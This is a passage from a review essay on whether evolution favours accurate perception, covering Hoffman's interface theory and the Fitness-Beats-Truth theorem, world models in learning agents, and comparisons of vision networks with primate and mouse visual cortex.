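| What the frog distinguishes | Average payoff, eggs | Average payoff, food |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Two percepts by salinity (levels 1–5; 6–11) | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Two percepts by egg payoff (4–8; all others) | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Three percepts by salinity (1–3; 4–8; 9–11) | 13.9 | 13.5 |
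| Three percepts by egg payoff (5–7; 3, 4, 8 and 9; all others) | 14.6 | 10.0 |
| All 11 levels | 14.9 | 14.0 |

With two percepts, the veridical frog chooses pools for its eggs barely better than chance, because the single boundary between its percepts falls beside the fitness peak and leaves good and bad pools on both sides. The interface frog does much better by seeing the freshest and the saltiest pools as the same. In Hoffman's simulations, interface strategies consistently took over the population and veridical ones effectively died out.

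A frog that sees all 11 levels does better at both goals than any other frog. The interface strategy wins only because the number of percepts is limited. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) worked through every case in a world of four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A perceiver that only separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 has one bit of information and always reports the first digit correctly. One that merges 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states has 1.5 bits on average, but reports the first digit correctly only 75% of the time. The first perceiver does better because it keeps the distinction the task requires. Adding distinctions without losing any can never lower the best attainable payoff, unless making the extra distinctions itself reduces the payoff.

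Singh and Prakash, in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, answer an objection from the psychologist John Hummel, who thought Hoffman's group had handicapped the veridical creature by misplacing the boundaries between its colours. In the group's example, four colours covered equal ranges of a resource, and the payoff peaked exactly at a boundary. Hummel pointed out that a colour centred on the peak would have guided the creature as well as the interface did. Singh and Prakash reply that moving the boundaries would make the creature's estimates of the resource's quantity less precise, and therefore less veridical.

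Their reply holds if "veridical" means as informative as possible about the quantity, but not if it means only that percepts preserve the world's order. The frog that sees pools as fresh, middling or salty preserves their order and gets most of the available payoff for both goals, while a third percept devoted to eggs adds 0.7 to the payoff for eggs and nothing to the payoff for food.

### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

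The results of a simulation depend on its details, so Hoffman's group looked for a general proof. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, compares two strategies for choosing among territories that a creature knows only through its sensory states. Creatures using either strategy have the same senses and know how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to produce each sensory state, and how much fitness it brings. Bayes' theorem uses the first two to give the probability P(w | x) that the world is in state w when the sensory state is x.

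The "Truth" creature takes the single most probable state of the world for each x, looks up the fitness of that state, and chooses the territory where it is highest. The "Fitness-only" creature averages over all the possible states:

F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x)

where f(w) is the fitness that state w brings. It chooses the territory with the highest F. The preprint of the paper gives an example with three foods and two sensations:

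| Food | Fitness | Probability given sensation 1 | Probability given sensation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth creature takes sensation 1 to mean food B, worth 4, and sensation 2 to mean food C, worth 3. It therefore chooses sensation 1, which is worth 5 on average. The Fitness-only creature chooses sensation 2, which is worth 6.6 on average because it carries a one-in-five chance of the excellent food A.

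Fitness-only can never have the lower expected payoff in its first choice, because it picks the highest F by definition. The only question is how often the two strategies choose differently. The preprint concludes that, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of sensory states. This is 1/3 for four sensory states, 0.8 for 11 and about 0.98 for 100. For three or fewer it guarantees nothing.

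The proof gets this figure by counting the ways the two strategies could choose the same territory, on the assumption that every pairing of their choices is equally likely. That assumption is plausible only if the fitness of the most likely state is a poor predictor of the average fitness of the others, and the proof allows fitness to vary arbitrarily from one state to the next. Where similar states have similar fitness, the two strategies will agree more often, so the bound is not an estimate of how often fitness beats truth in nature.

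The Fitness Beats Truth theorem compares two strategies for using the same senses, rather than accurate senses with an interface. The winning strategy still calculates how probable each state of the world is, then weighs the consequences of each state by that probability, as Bayesian decision theory recommends. Truth loses because it ignores every state except the most likely one. Someone who thinks that perception estimates the real state of the world can accept the theorem and conclude only that perception should represent uncertainty.

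Hoffman's group uses the result differently. The published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), assumes that perception involves inferring states of the objective world, and argues that even then a creature gains nothing by estimating the true state. The preprint then rejects that assumption and proposes that the inference takes place among a species' own representations. The theorem does not establish this step, because it requires the winning creature to have correct probabilities for the world's states.

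### Many goals, one way of seeing

The frog whose two percepts are tuned to egg-laying chooses its food at random. The frog that sorts pools by salinity scores 3.2 points less than this frog each time it lays eggs and 3.0 points more each time it eats, so which frog is fitter depends on how often each need arises. Creatures in Hoffman's earlier simulations had only one payoff function. Berke and colleagues tested the effect of increasing the number of payoff functions.

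Each simulation started with 1,000 agents, each with a random mapping from 11 resource levels to two percepts, red and green. A mapping counted as veridical if all the red levels lay on one side of all the green ones, which is true of about 1% of the 2,048 possible mappings. Each generation made 100 choices among 2 to 11 resources. For every choice, the program drew one payoff function from a set and identified it to the agents. Each agent calculated whether red or green resources had the higher average payoff under that function and took one of that colour. An agent could therefore choose red under one payoff function and green under another, but it always perceived a given resource level as the same colour.

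Agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colours in an offspring's mapping had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping. Berke and colleagues excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall, because those trivially favour accurate perception. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine set sizes.

With one payoff function, a veridical mapping ended up as the most common mapping in 8% of simulations, mostly because the best resources happened to lie towards one end and a single boundary suited the payoff. The share rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. In the final generations with 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents divided the levels as evenly as possible, with five on one side and six on the other. Another 11% had mappings that were veridical except for the colour of one level at the end of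 the range.

The result depends on smooth payoffs. Neighbouring levels had similar payoffs under every function, while the two ends of the scale might be equally good for one goal and very different for the next. Grouping neighbours therefore stays useful when the goal changes. Berke and colleagues expect that no mapping would do better than another if payoffs jumped unpredictably between neighbours. They consider smoothness a fair assumption because an animal would have little reason to perceive a quantity unrelated to its payoffs.

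Two hundred is a large number of goals for an animal such as a frog, but many of the randomly drawn payoff functions were nearly the same. A second study used only two payoff functions and varied how much they overlapped, running 100 simulations of 500 generations at each of 90 levels of overlap. When the two functions were almost identical, 90% of simulations produced an interface. When they overlapped by about half, 91% produced veridical perception, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did. This is probably because two payoffs with little overlap peak in different places, so a single boundary between the peaks gives the agent one colour that is good for the first goal and another that is good for the second.

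The same effect appears in the four-state world without evolution. Reporting either digit alone takes one bit, but a perceiver that must report whichever digit is requested, without error, has to distinguish all four states.

*Between Interface and Truth*, a mathematical analysis posted in March 2026, gives a general theory for agents that use one fixed encoding for every task. Two states of the world are equivalent if no task requires the agent to tell them apart. Selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions between non-equivalent states, as far as the agent's capacity allows, which the paper calls "ecological veridicality". The number of these distinctions grows as tasks become more varied. With a single task, selection can still favour an interface over accurate perception. Even with many tasks, an animal can lose real distinctions that none of them requires.

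### How much the result assumes

Berke and colleagues argue that if perception does not change with an animal's goals, having many goals will make it accurate. They think human vision meets this condition. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. Some studies had found that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack, but the effect vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the question remains deeply controversial.

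In the stripe experiments, training for reward changed how precisely people saw diagonals, which is evidence that payoffs can alter perception. But that change took hundreds of trials and affected only precision, whereas a perceptual interface that avoided the argument from many goals would have to group stimuli differently whenever the animal switched from eating to fleeing.

Singh and Prakash suggest that an animal could avoid such switching by having several representations, each serving a collection of similar goals. The number of representations would depend on the resources each one requires. Berke and colleagues similarly concede that if an agent can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks, each dimension can specialise in one task and remain an interface. Whether selection favours accurate perception therefore depends on how many different goals share each representation.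 Berke and colleagues think humans have far more goals than they could have specialised percepts for, while a dung beetle may have only one goal for its ball of dung. These guesses are reasonable, but the simulations do not test them.

"Veridical" perception can also be less detailed than the word might suggest. An agent that sees five resource levels as red and the other six as green can tell only whether the resource is plentiful or scarce. Berke and colleagues conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is, after all", but their simulations support only the claim that percepts preserve an order the programmers had already given the resource levels. Hoffman makes the more radical claim that space, time and objects are themselves the wrong terms for describing reality. A simulation that begins with 11 ordered resource levels cannot test that claim.

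The philosopher Jonathan Cohen argues on the blog Leiter Reports (2019) that the winning creatures in Hoffman's games do represent something accurately, namely payoffs. The games show only that accurate representation of payoffs beats accurate representation of resources when the designers have made the two diverge. Singh and Prakash reply that selection never requires an accurate representation of payoffs, only one slightly better tuned to them than a competitor's. Hoffman adds that payoffs, unlike resources, would not exist without the organism. Neither reply shows that the winning percepts carry no accurate information, so the dispute is largely about what should count as part of the world.

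### Changing needs and learning within a lifetime

An interface evolves to suit particular payoffs, which may change. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, object that Hoffman's model does not account for changes in the environment. Suppose the best salinity for the frog's eggs moves from level 6 to level 9. The two percepts that suited the old payoff are now worth nearly the same on average (9.2 and 9.0), so they are almost useless for guiding the frog. The two percepts that follow salinity go from 9.2 and 11.0 to 0.4 and 16.3, so they guide the frog better than before. If the best salinity moved to level 3 instead, a frog with these percepts would only need to switch its preference to the fresher one.

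Singh and Prakash reply that interface strategies could in principle adapt as quickly as veridical ones. According to the preprint of the theorem, Fitness-only keeps its advantage at every moment, even when fitness functions change rapidly. But this assumes that the creature always knows the current fitness function. An animal that inherits a fixed grouping cannot use that knowledge if the grouping has already merged the good pools with the bad.

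Berke and colleagues also cite an objection from the vision scientist Barton Anderson, who argued in 2015 that Hoffman's games leave out adaptation during an animal's lifetime. If too little salt and too much salt produce the same percept, an animal can tell that something is wrong but not whether to seek salt or avoid it. Anderson concluded that perceived saltiness should rise steadily with the amount of salt, while the animal's preference peaks at an intermediate amount. Hoffman uses payoffs that peak in this way as evidence against veridical perception, but Anderson sees them as a reason to expect it.

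Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied that an animal can restore its balance without perceiving the amount. It can try an action, then continue if its condition improves or reverse if it doesn't. They also pointed out that food contains too many vitamins, minerals and amino acids for an animal to track each one, though it can still learn which foods benefit it. They cited megapodes, birds that live independently from the day they hatch, as proof that innate perception can maintain the body's balance without further learning.

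Trial and error makes an interface workable, and the point about nutrients is good. But each trial takes time and may do harm, and an animal that could perceive the direction of the imbalance would avoid half of these trials. The megapodes are weaker evidence, because they show that a chick can hatch with adequate perception but not that this perception groups things by payoff.

### Moving through space

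The creatures in the theorem only choose a territory. Worden (2024) argues in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* that the result holds only for choices this simple. Such a choice carries little information, so a rough shortcut can produce it. An animal that runs, grasps, throws or dodges has to make long sequences of finely graded movements that all depend on the same surrounding space.

Worden describes how a bee could build a model of that space. Each sighting of a flower places it somewhere along a line from the bee's eye. As the bee flies, it sees the flower from different positions, and the lines nearly cross at the flower's location. The method works because most things stay still while the bee moves. The model also lets the bee detect an object that has moved by itself, which is hard to do from the image alone because the bee's own flight moves everything in view.

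A distorted map of space might help with one of these tasks, but it would usually impair the others. If straight lines in the world were far from straight in the animal's model, it would reach and land less accurately, even if the distortion helped it choose food. Worden accepts that interface perception is adequate for sorting things into categories, such as whether something is a suitable mate. This distinction between spatial perception and categorisation is useful, and it fits Berke's result, since moving around serves almost every goal an animal has.

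Singh and Prakash had earlier explained spatial perception without appealing to real space. They suggest that three-dimensional objects are an efficient perceptual format that works adequately for many fitness functions. But a format that guides every reach and landing has to preserve the relations that make those movements succeed, and those relations are much of what scientists mean by the structure of space.

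Worden's more specific claim, that animals' models of space are close to the best their senses allow, has less support. He relies partly on informal observation, such as the precision with which insects land. In his program, small errors in memory sharply degrade the model, and he expects errors of that size if neurons store locations in their firing rates. He proposes that a wave in the brain stores the locations instead, but this idea is speculative. It would be simpler to suppose that animals manage with a less precise model. His objection to the theorem does not depend on the wave or on near-perfect precision.

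### Models that keep only what predicts reward

Engineers face a similar choice when they give an artificial agent a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that world models differ in which parts of the world they represent, and in how much detail, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions. A driving agent could try to predict every leaf and cloud in its camera image, or only what affects its reward.

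Bisimulation is a precise rule for deciding which states an agent may merge. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every class C of bisimilar states,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

where R is the expected immediate reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability of moving from s into class C. Two scenes that differ only in their clouds satisfy both conditions, so the agent can treat them as one state without losing any reward.

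Bisimulation resembles interface perception, but it also takes future payoffs into account. Two pools might be equally bad for eggs today, one because it is too fresh and the other because it is too salty. If both are drying out, the fresh pool will become suitable and the salty one will get worse. An interface tuned to today's payoff treats the pools as the same, while bisimulation distinguishes them. An agent that plans ahead, even with reward as its only objective, therefore regains the distinction between too little and too much that Anderson thought an animal needs.

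Value equivalence applies a similar idea to the whole model. Planning algorithms repeatedly calculate

Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

where π is a policy, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, r is the reward, and v(s′) is the value the agent places on the next state. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same result for all of them. Its predictions about everything else can be wrong.

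With one policy and one value function, many false models pass this test. Each added policy or value function can eliminate some of them, and when every policy and every value function is included, only the true model remains. If v is zero everywhere, the model must have the right reward for each action to pass. If v is then 1 for one state and 0 for all others, the model must also have the right probability of reaching that state. Repeating this for every state fixes all the probabilities. This is the mathematical counterpart of what happened to Berke's agents as their goals multiplied, although here the modeller has already decided what counts as a state.

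### What a competent agent must have learned

Value equivalence is a criterion for which models are good enough for planning. It doesn't address whether an agent that learns what to do without building an explicit model can avoid learning how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must learn this if it is competent at enough goals that take several steps.

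The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the true state in full and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

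If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then recover an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals with 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error at 100 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and have almost no information about rare events.

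In their proof, Richens and colleagues give the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent tends to choose the option more likely to succeed, so each choice reveals which option that is, and a series of choices narrows down the underlying probabilities. They need only a small set of these goals, not every possible goal.

They also prove that the result does not hold for agents that optimise only the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its behaviour gives no information about the transition probabilities. This supports Worden's criticism of the Fitness-Beats-Truth game, in which a creature makes one choice and collects its payoff, so the game could hardly reward knowledge of how the world changes.

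In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on increasing amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the true state from the start, so it cannot show that competence would lead the agent to divide up the world correctly. It also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their surroundings, which is closer to an animal's situation.

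The theorem is also difficult to apply to animals because they can die. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, and a dead animal cannot come back to life. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could have pushed animals to learn world models, because it rules out repeated attempts. They may be right, but the theorem does not prove it.

An earlier result, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, concerns changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that an agent must have learned a causal model of its world if it can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts, which are changes between the conditions of training and those of use. This requires more knowledge than handling new goals. Suppose reeds grow only around fresh pools. A frog that pursues new goals among the same pools needs to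 know only that reeds and fresh water go together. If someone cuts the reeds down, the frog also needs to know that the reeds did not make the water fresh. An agent can still pursue the wrong goal in a changed world that it understands well.

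## Object recognition as an objective: network models of primate and mouse vision

An animal with many goals benefits from knowing what the things around it are, so recognising objects is a plausible general objective for vision. Unlike the evolutionary games, this objective is also supported by comparisons between trained networks and recordings from real brains. The best evidence for task accuracy as the objective of vision is that, for several years, networks that named objects more accurately also better predicted how neurons in a monkey's brain respond to pictures.

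### Comparing a network with a brain

Researchers show a monkey a large set of photographs and record how strongly each neuron responds to each one. They then give the same photographs to a trained network and note the activity of its units, layer by layer. No unit corresponds to a particular neuron, so they estimate a neuron's response ŷ as a weighted sum of the activity in one layer:

ŷ = w·z + b

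where z is the list of unit activities, w the list of weights and b a constant. They fit the weights using some of the photographs and predict the neuron's responses to the rest. The network itself does not change. The score, called neural alignment, is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over neurons and adjusted for noise. A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice. If noise limits even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.8, a network that reaches 0.6 gets an adjusted score of 0.75.

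Another method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights. For every pair of photographs, it measures how much the brain's two responses differ and how much the network's do, then correlates the two sets of differences. If a monkey's neurons respond similarly to a dog and a cat but differently to a chair, the network scores well when its units do the same.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes a 2014 study in which Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system that is important for recognising objects. Units in networks trained for tasks such as object recognition responded to images much as the neurons did. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to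 predict their responses. This supported the theory that primate vision evolved to recognise objects quickly despite changes in how they appear.

As networks became more accurate, their choices in recognition experiments also became more like people's, including which pictures they got wrong. Networks trained to classify objects also predict which objects people judge to be similar and which parts of a picture stand out, but they have more trouble with visual illusions.

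### Better classifiers, worse predictors

Linsley and colleagues argue that this relationship has broken down. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that networks usually sort into 1,000 categories. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well models predict brain recordings, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting neurons' responses in the inferotemporal cortex, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that level, the best models explained roughly half of the variance in the responses. Above it, more accurate models made worse predictions.

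Brain-Score accepts models from anyone, often with little information about how they were made. Linsley and colleagues therefore ran their own test, comparing several hundred networks from a standard library that covers a decade of computer vision with neural recordings from monkeys that had looked at different places in natural images. Of the networks, 111 (30%) reached human-level accuracy, and another four exceeded it. Alignment with the neural recordings again rose and then fell as accuracy increased. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with better-than-human accuracy, matched the recordings no better than a network from 2019.

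They also looked for features of the networks that could account for the change. Among the less accurate networks, alignment increased with accuracy and with the amount of training data. None of the features they examined, including size, depth, layer type and training data, explained the differences among the more accurate networks.

They suggest this is because the newer networks recognise objects differently from people. They tested this with an online game in which players highlighted the parts of a picture that would help a "student" network recognise the object. Different players highlighted similar parts. For each network, the researchers made a comparable map by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's decision. They correlated the human and network maps.

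A network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variance. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks, as they relied more on background textures, watermarks and other features that people thought unimportant. The ImageNet training objective specifies the correct label but not which features the network should use to find it. A watermark that appears mainly on pictures of one kind of object therefore helps the network, though it would be no use to a monkey.

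Linsley and colleagues' remedy, called harmonisation, adds a second objective to ImageNet training, which is to make the network's importance maps resemble the human ones. Harmonised networks predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex better and responded to misleading images more like people do. Networks of this type can therefore learn to classify objects without becoming less brain-like. But harmonisation trains networks to use the features people use, so it does not explain why people came to use them.

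To find that out, Linsley and colleagues want researchers to train networks on something closer to an animal's experience, with images that change continuously as the viewer moves and acts, and learning objectives that could have shaped a biological visual system. They acknowledge that earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results. Their evidence that one objective stopped producing better models is a good reason to try others, but it doesn't yet show that an ecological objective would do better.

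### A plateau instead of a fall

Newer results make the fall itself less certain. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of brain data. Three came from electrodes in macaques and five from human brain scans or recordings of electrical and magnetic activity outside the head. Most of the networks belonged to a suite that varied size, architecture and training data systematically, with between 565 and 1.4 million training images. The researchers summarised the results with the curve

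S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is alignment and X is the amount of training data, the number of adjustable connections in the network, or the computation used to train it. E is the level that alignment approaches as X grows, and A, λ and α are constants fitted to the data.

In every dataset, alignment rose and then levelled off. Extra training images raised it more than extra connections did. Architecture mattered mainly when images were scarce. A network with a brain-inspired design did well after very little training, but the others caught up after training on more images.

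A curve of this form cannot turn downwards, so a good fit alone is not evidence against a fall. Better evidence comes from 12 networks outside the suite, which Gokce and colleagues had not used to fit the curves. These networks, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, followed the same trends and levelled off instead of getting worse.

Gokce and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to have higher average alignment. Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation was 0.67 for the 142 trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for the 124 trained on Ecoset, another labelled image collection. The correlation was stronger in later visual areas. In one macaque dataset, across ImageNet networks of every accuracy, it was 0.62 in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex; 0.78 in V4, an intermediate area; and 0.82 in the inferotemporal cortex.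 One would expect this pattern if the later areas are specialised for recognising objects.

These results conflict less with those of Linsley and colleagues than they seem to. A correlation calculated from 40% accuracy upwards can be positive even if alignment falls once accuracy passes 70%. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy, while Gokce and colleagues included all the networks and averaged over eight datasets. Gokce and colleagues also compared accuracy only among networks trained on up to 1.4 million labelled images. Many of the most accurate networks in the older study had first learned from much larger collections, sometimes with captions.

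The choice of networks and their training data probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. The comparison measure is a less likely cause, because both studies predicted neural responses from weighted sums of network activations, and Gokce and colleagues found similar trends with representational similarity analysis. Both studies support the conclusion that, past a certain point, improving a network's classification accuracy does little to make it a better model of visual cortex, but whether further improvement makes it a worse one remains uncertain.

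Gokce and colleagues also trained some networks further on brain recordings while continuing to train them on ImageNet. In one network, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks changed in the same directions. Alignment dropped when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, so the small gain came from real information about the brain.

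The largest improvements came from using more recordings to fit the weights in the comparison. This changes neither the network nor its objective, so a low alignment score may reflect a shortage of brain data as well as a fault in the model.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

If brains resemble classifiers because both need to name objects, a network that learns only very broad categories should resemble brains less. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested this by changing the number of classes while keeping the architecture, images and training procedure the same.

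They took a trained network and found the direction along which its responses to ImageNet varied most. Splitting the images at the median along that direction gave two classes. Splitting along the next direction as well gave four, and adding a third gave eight. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels. An eight-class label carries at most 3 bits of information about each image, compared with about 10 bits for a 1,000-class label.

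Networks trained on as few as eight classes aligned with the macaque inferotemporal cortex, and with the corresponding areas in people, as well as or better than networks trained on 1,000. They did even better on human judgements of similarity. These were 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, who picked the odd one out of three objects at a time from a set of 1,854 kinds. An eight-class network agreed with these judgements more closely than any other pretrained network that Mehta and Bonner tried, including some trained on far more data. It did better than the 1,000-class network on 82% of the objects. Coarse training on just 10,000 images also produced closer agreement than 1,000-class training on the full set of about a million.

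The main experiments used a simple network with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The pattern also appeared in three newer architectures, though these tests used only one trained network per condition. The choice of classes did matter. When Mehta and Bonner grouped images into classes by raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, alignment fell below that of an untrained network.

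The labels came from networks that had already learned fine distinctions, so some of that knowledge could have passed to the new networks. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these labels did as well as one trained on 1,000 classes on the human visual areas, and better on the similarity judgements. This answers much of the objection, but the test was favourable because they chose distinctions that neuroscientists had already found important in organising the same part of the brain.

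The size of the advantage also depends partly on the measure. The main results used representational similarity analysis, which probably favours networks that separate images into broad clusters, as people's judgements do. When Mehta and Bonner fitted weights instead, they still concluded that coarse training was enough to match 1,000-class training. This is the safer claim, and it still weakens the case for inferring an object-naming objective from neural alignment, because a network can resemble the inferotemporal cortex without having learned to tell a leopard from a house cat.

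People and monkeys can make such distinctions, and Mehta and Bonner agree that these require further learning. But broad classes are closer to the feedback an animal could receive in its niche. Monkeys aren't taught the names of 1,000 objects, but food, danger and other consequences could teach them some broad distinctions. Mehta and Bonner suggest that reward signals and connections from the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, might carry such feedback to visual cortex. This is speculation, and their experiments did not include rewards.

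### Mouse cortex and the blurred photograph

Object naming is a less natural objective for mice, which see in much less detail than monkeys and rely heavily on vision for moving around. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) asked which networks best predict neural responses in the mouse's visual areas, using recordings from mice that had viewed 118 natural scenes 50 times each. They first measured how well one mouse's neurons could predict another's, because a model can't reasonably be expected to do better than a second mouse.

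Earlier studies had used VGG16, a 16-layer network trained to name objects in fairly sharp images. It reached 56% of the mouse-to-mouse level. The best new model reached 90%. It used the first four layers of AlexNet, a much shallower network, and was trained on unlabelled images only 64 pixels wide. Its contrastive training objective taught it to give similar responses to altered versions of the same picture and different responses to different pictures.

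The following scores are corrected for noise but not divided by the mouse-to-mouse level, which was about 46%. For the network trained without labels, the ImageNet figure comes from a simple classifier added after training.

| Network | Image width | Trained with labels? | ImageNet accuracy | Neural prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 224 pixels | Yes | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | 64 pixels | Yes | 58.3% | 33.2% |
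| AlexNet | 64 pixels | Yes | 36.2% | 37.3% |
| AlexNet | 64 pixels | No | 16.1% | 41.3% |

Each step made the network worse at naming objects but better at predicting mouse neural responses. Lower resolution added about 7 points to the prediction score, the shallower architecture 4, and the change of objective 4. The objective accounts for a little over a quarter of the improvement. VGG16 trained on small images without labels scored 37.8%, so changing the objective before the architecture gives a similar gain.

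The training objective had a modest but consistent effect. Nayebi and colleagues trained 12 architectures both with labels and with the same contrastive method, and the contrastive version predicted the mouse data better in all 12. Removing labels was not enough by itself, since networks trained to estimate depth did worse than those trained with labels in all three architectures where the researchers tried both.

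An untrained network of similar depth scored 32.8%, well above the original VGG16. Low resolution and a shallow structure were therefore enough to achieve most of the best model's score without any training, so a high score is not a reliable measure of how well the training objective matches evolution's.

Nayebi and colleagues think the contrastive objective works because it produces a general-purpose representation that a small brain can use for many tasks. To test this, they used their networks as the visual system of a simulated rodent with a realistic body, which had to navigate a virtual environment for rewards. The network trained without labels transferred better to this task than the one trained with labels. This fits the simulations by Berke and colleagues, in which having many goals favoured a representation that was not tied to any one payoff.

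The contrastive objective is still not an ecological one, since it doesn't involve food, danger or anything else that matters to a mouse. The training images were ImageNet photographs, chosen for categories that interest people. The objective separates every picture from every other, which is a finer distinction than sorting them into 1,000 classes, whereas eight broad classes were enough for models of primate vision. Earlier work had found contrastive and label-based training about equally good for primates. No single level of detail in the objective seems to produce the best model of every visual system.

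### Mice and agents on the same foraging task

The mouse recordings used still photographs, but a mouse normally uses vision while moving. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which mice and artificial agents performed the same task. The mouse stood on a floating ball with its head held still, and turned the ball to move through a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and windblown grass. It had five seconds to reach a grey object about as bright as its surroundings.

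The mice were thirsty, and each success earned them a few microlitres of water. They learned the task in about 13 sessions, and expert mice then succeeded in more than 70% of trials. The agents received small grey images of the same landscape. Their reward was 20 for reaching the object and −1 for every other step, so they learned to reach it quickly.

One of the competition's two parts tested robustness by adding fog and three other visual disturbances that the entrants had not seen. The score gave equal weight to the average success rate and the success rate in the worst condition. In the organisers' first tests, mice still did well under difficult conditions in which basic agents often failed.

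The other part tested neural alignment. The organisers showed each trained agent what the mice had seen and used the agent's internal activity to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons in up to eight visual areas. Entrants could not use brain data in training, so any resemblance between the agent's activity and the mice's would have to come from the architecture or from learning the task.

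A team from Ho Chi Minh City won both parts. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, report a robustness score of 95.4%, based on an average success rate of 96.8% and a worst-case rate of 94.0%. Their agent had only two convolutional layers, while a 24-layer network scored 66.0%. Rescaling the brightness of the incoming image was the most useful addition, raising the score from 91.8% to 95.4%. Adding artificial weather to another network's training cut its score from 87.7% to 59.8%. On this task at least, an agent could cope with bad viewing conditions without a deep or elaborate visual system.

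For neural alignment, the team's best entry was a deeper network with 17.8 million adjustable connections, which scored 0.1517. The simple network, with 1.4 million, scored 0.1451. Pham and colleagues conclude that simple networks are better for robust behaviour, while resemblance to the brain requires greater capacity. The second conclusion has little support, because versions of the deep network saved at different stages of training ranged from 0.1467 to 0.1517, and the lowest was only 0.0016 above the simple network.

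These scores are not comparable with the 90% in the earlier mouse study, because the competition used uncorrected correlations with noisy recordings from moving animals. A mouse's movement and engagement in a task also affect its visual cortex, and an agent that receives only the images has no direct access to either.

The reward in this task is closer to an ecological objective than an image label is, but it covers only one goal. An agent that always seeks the same grey object can ignore most of the landscape. A mouse uses its visual cortex for many other purposes. Pham and colleagues suggest this may be why the best agent for the task was not the best match for the brain.

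### Inferring an objective from a prediction score

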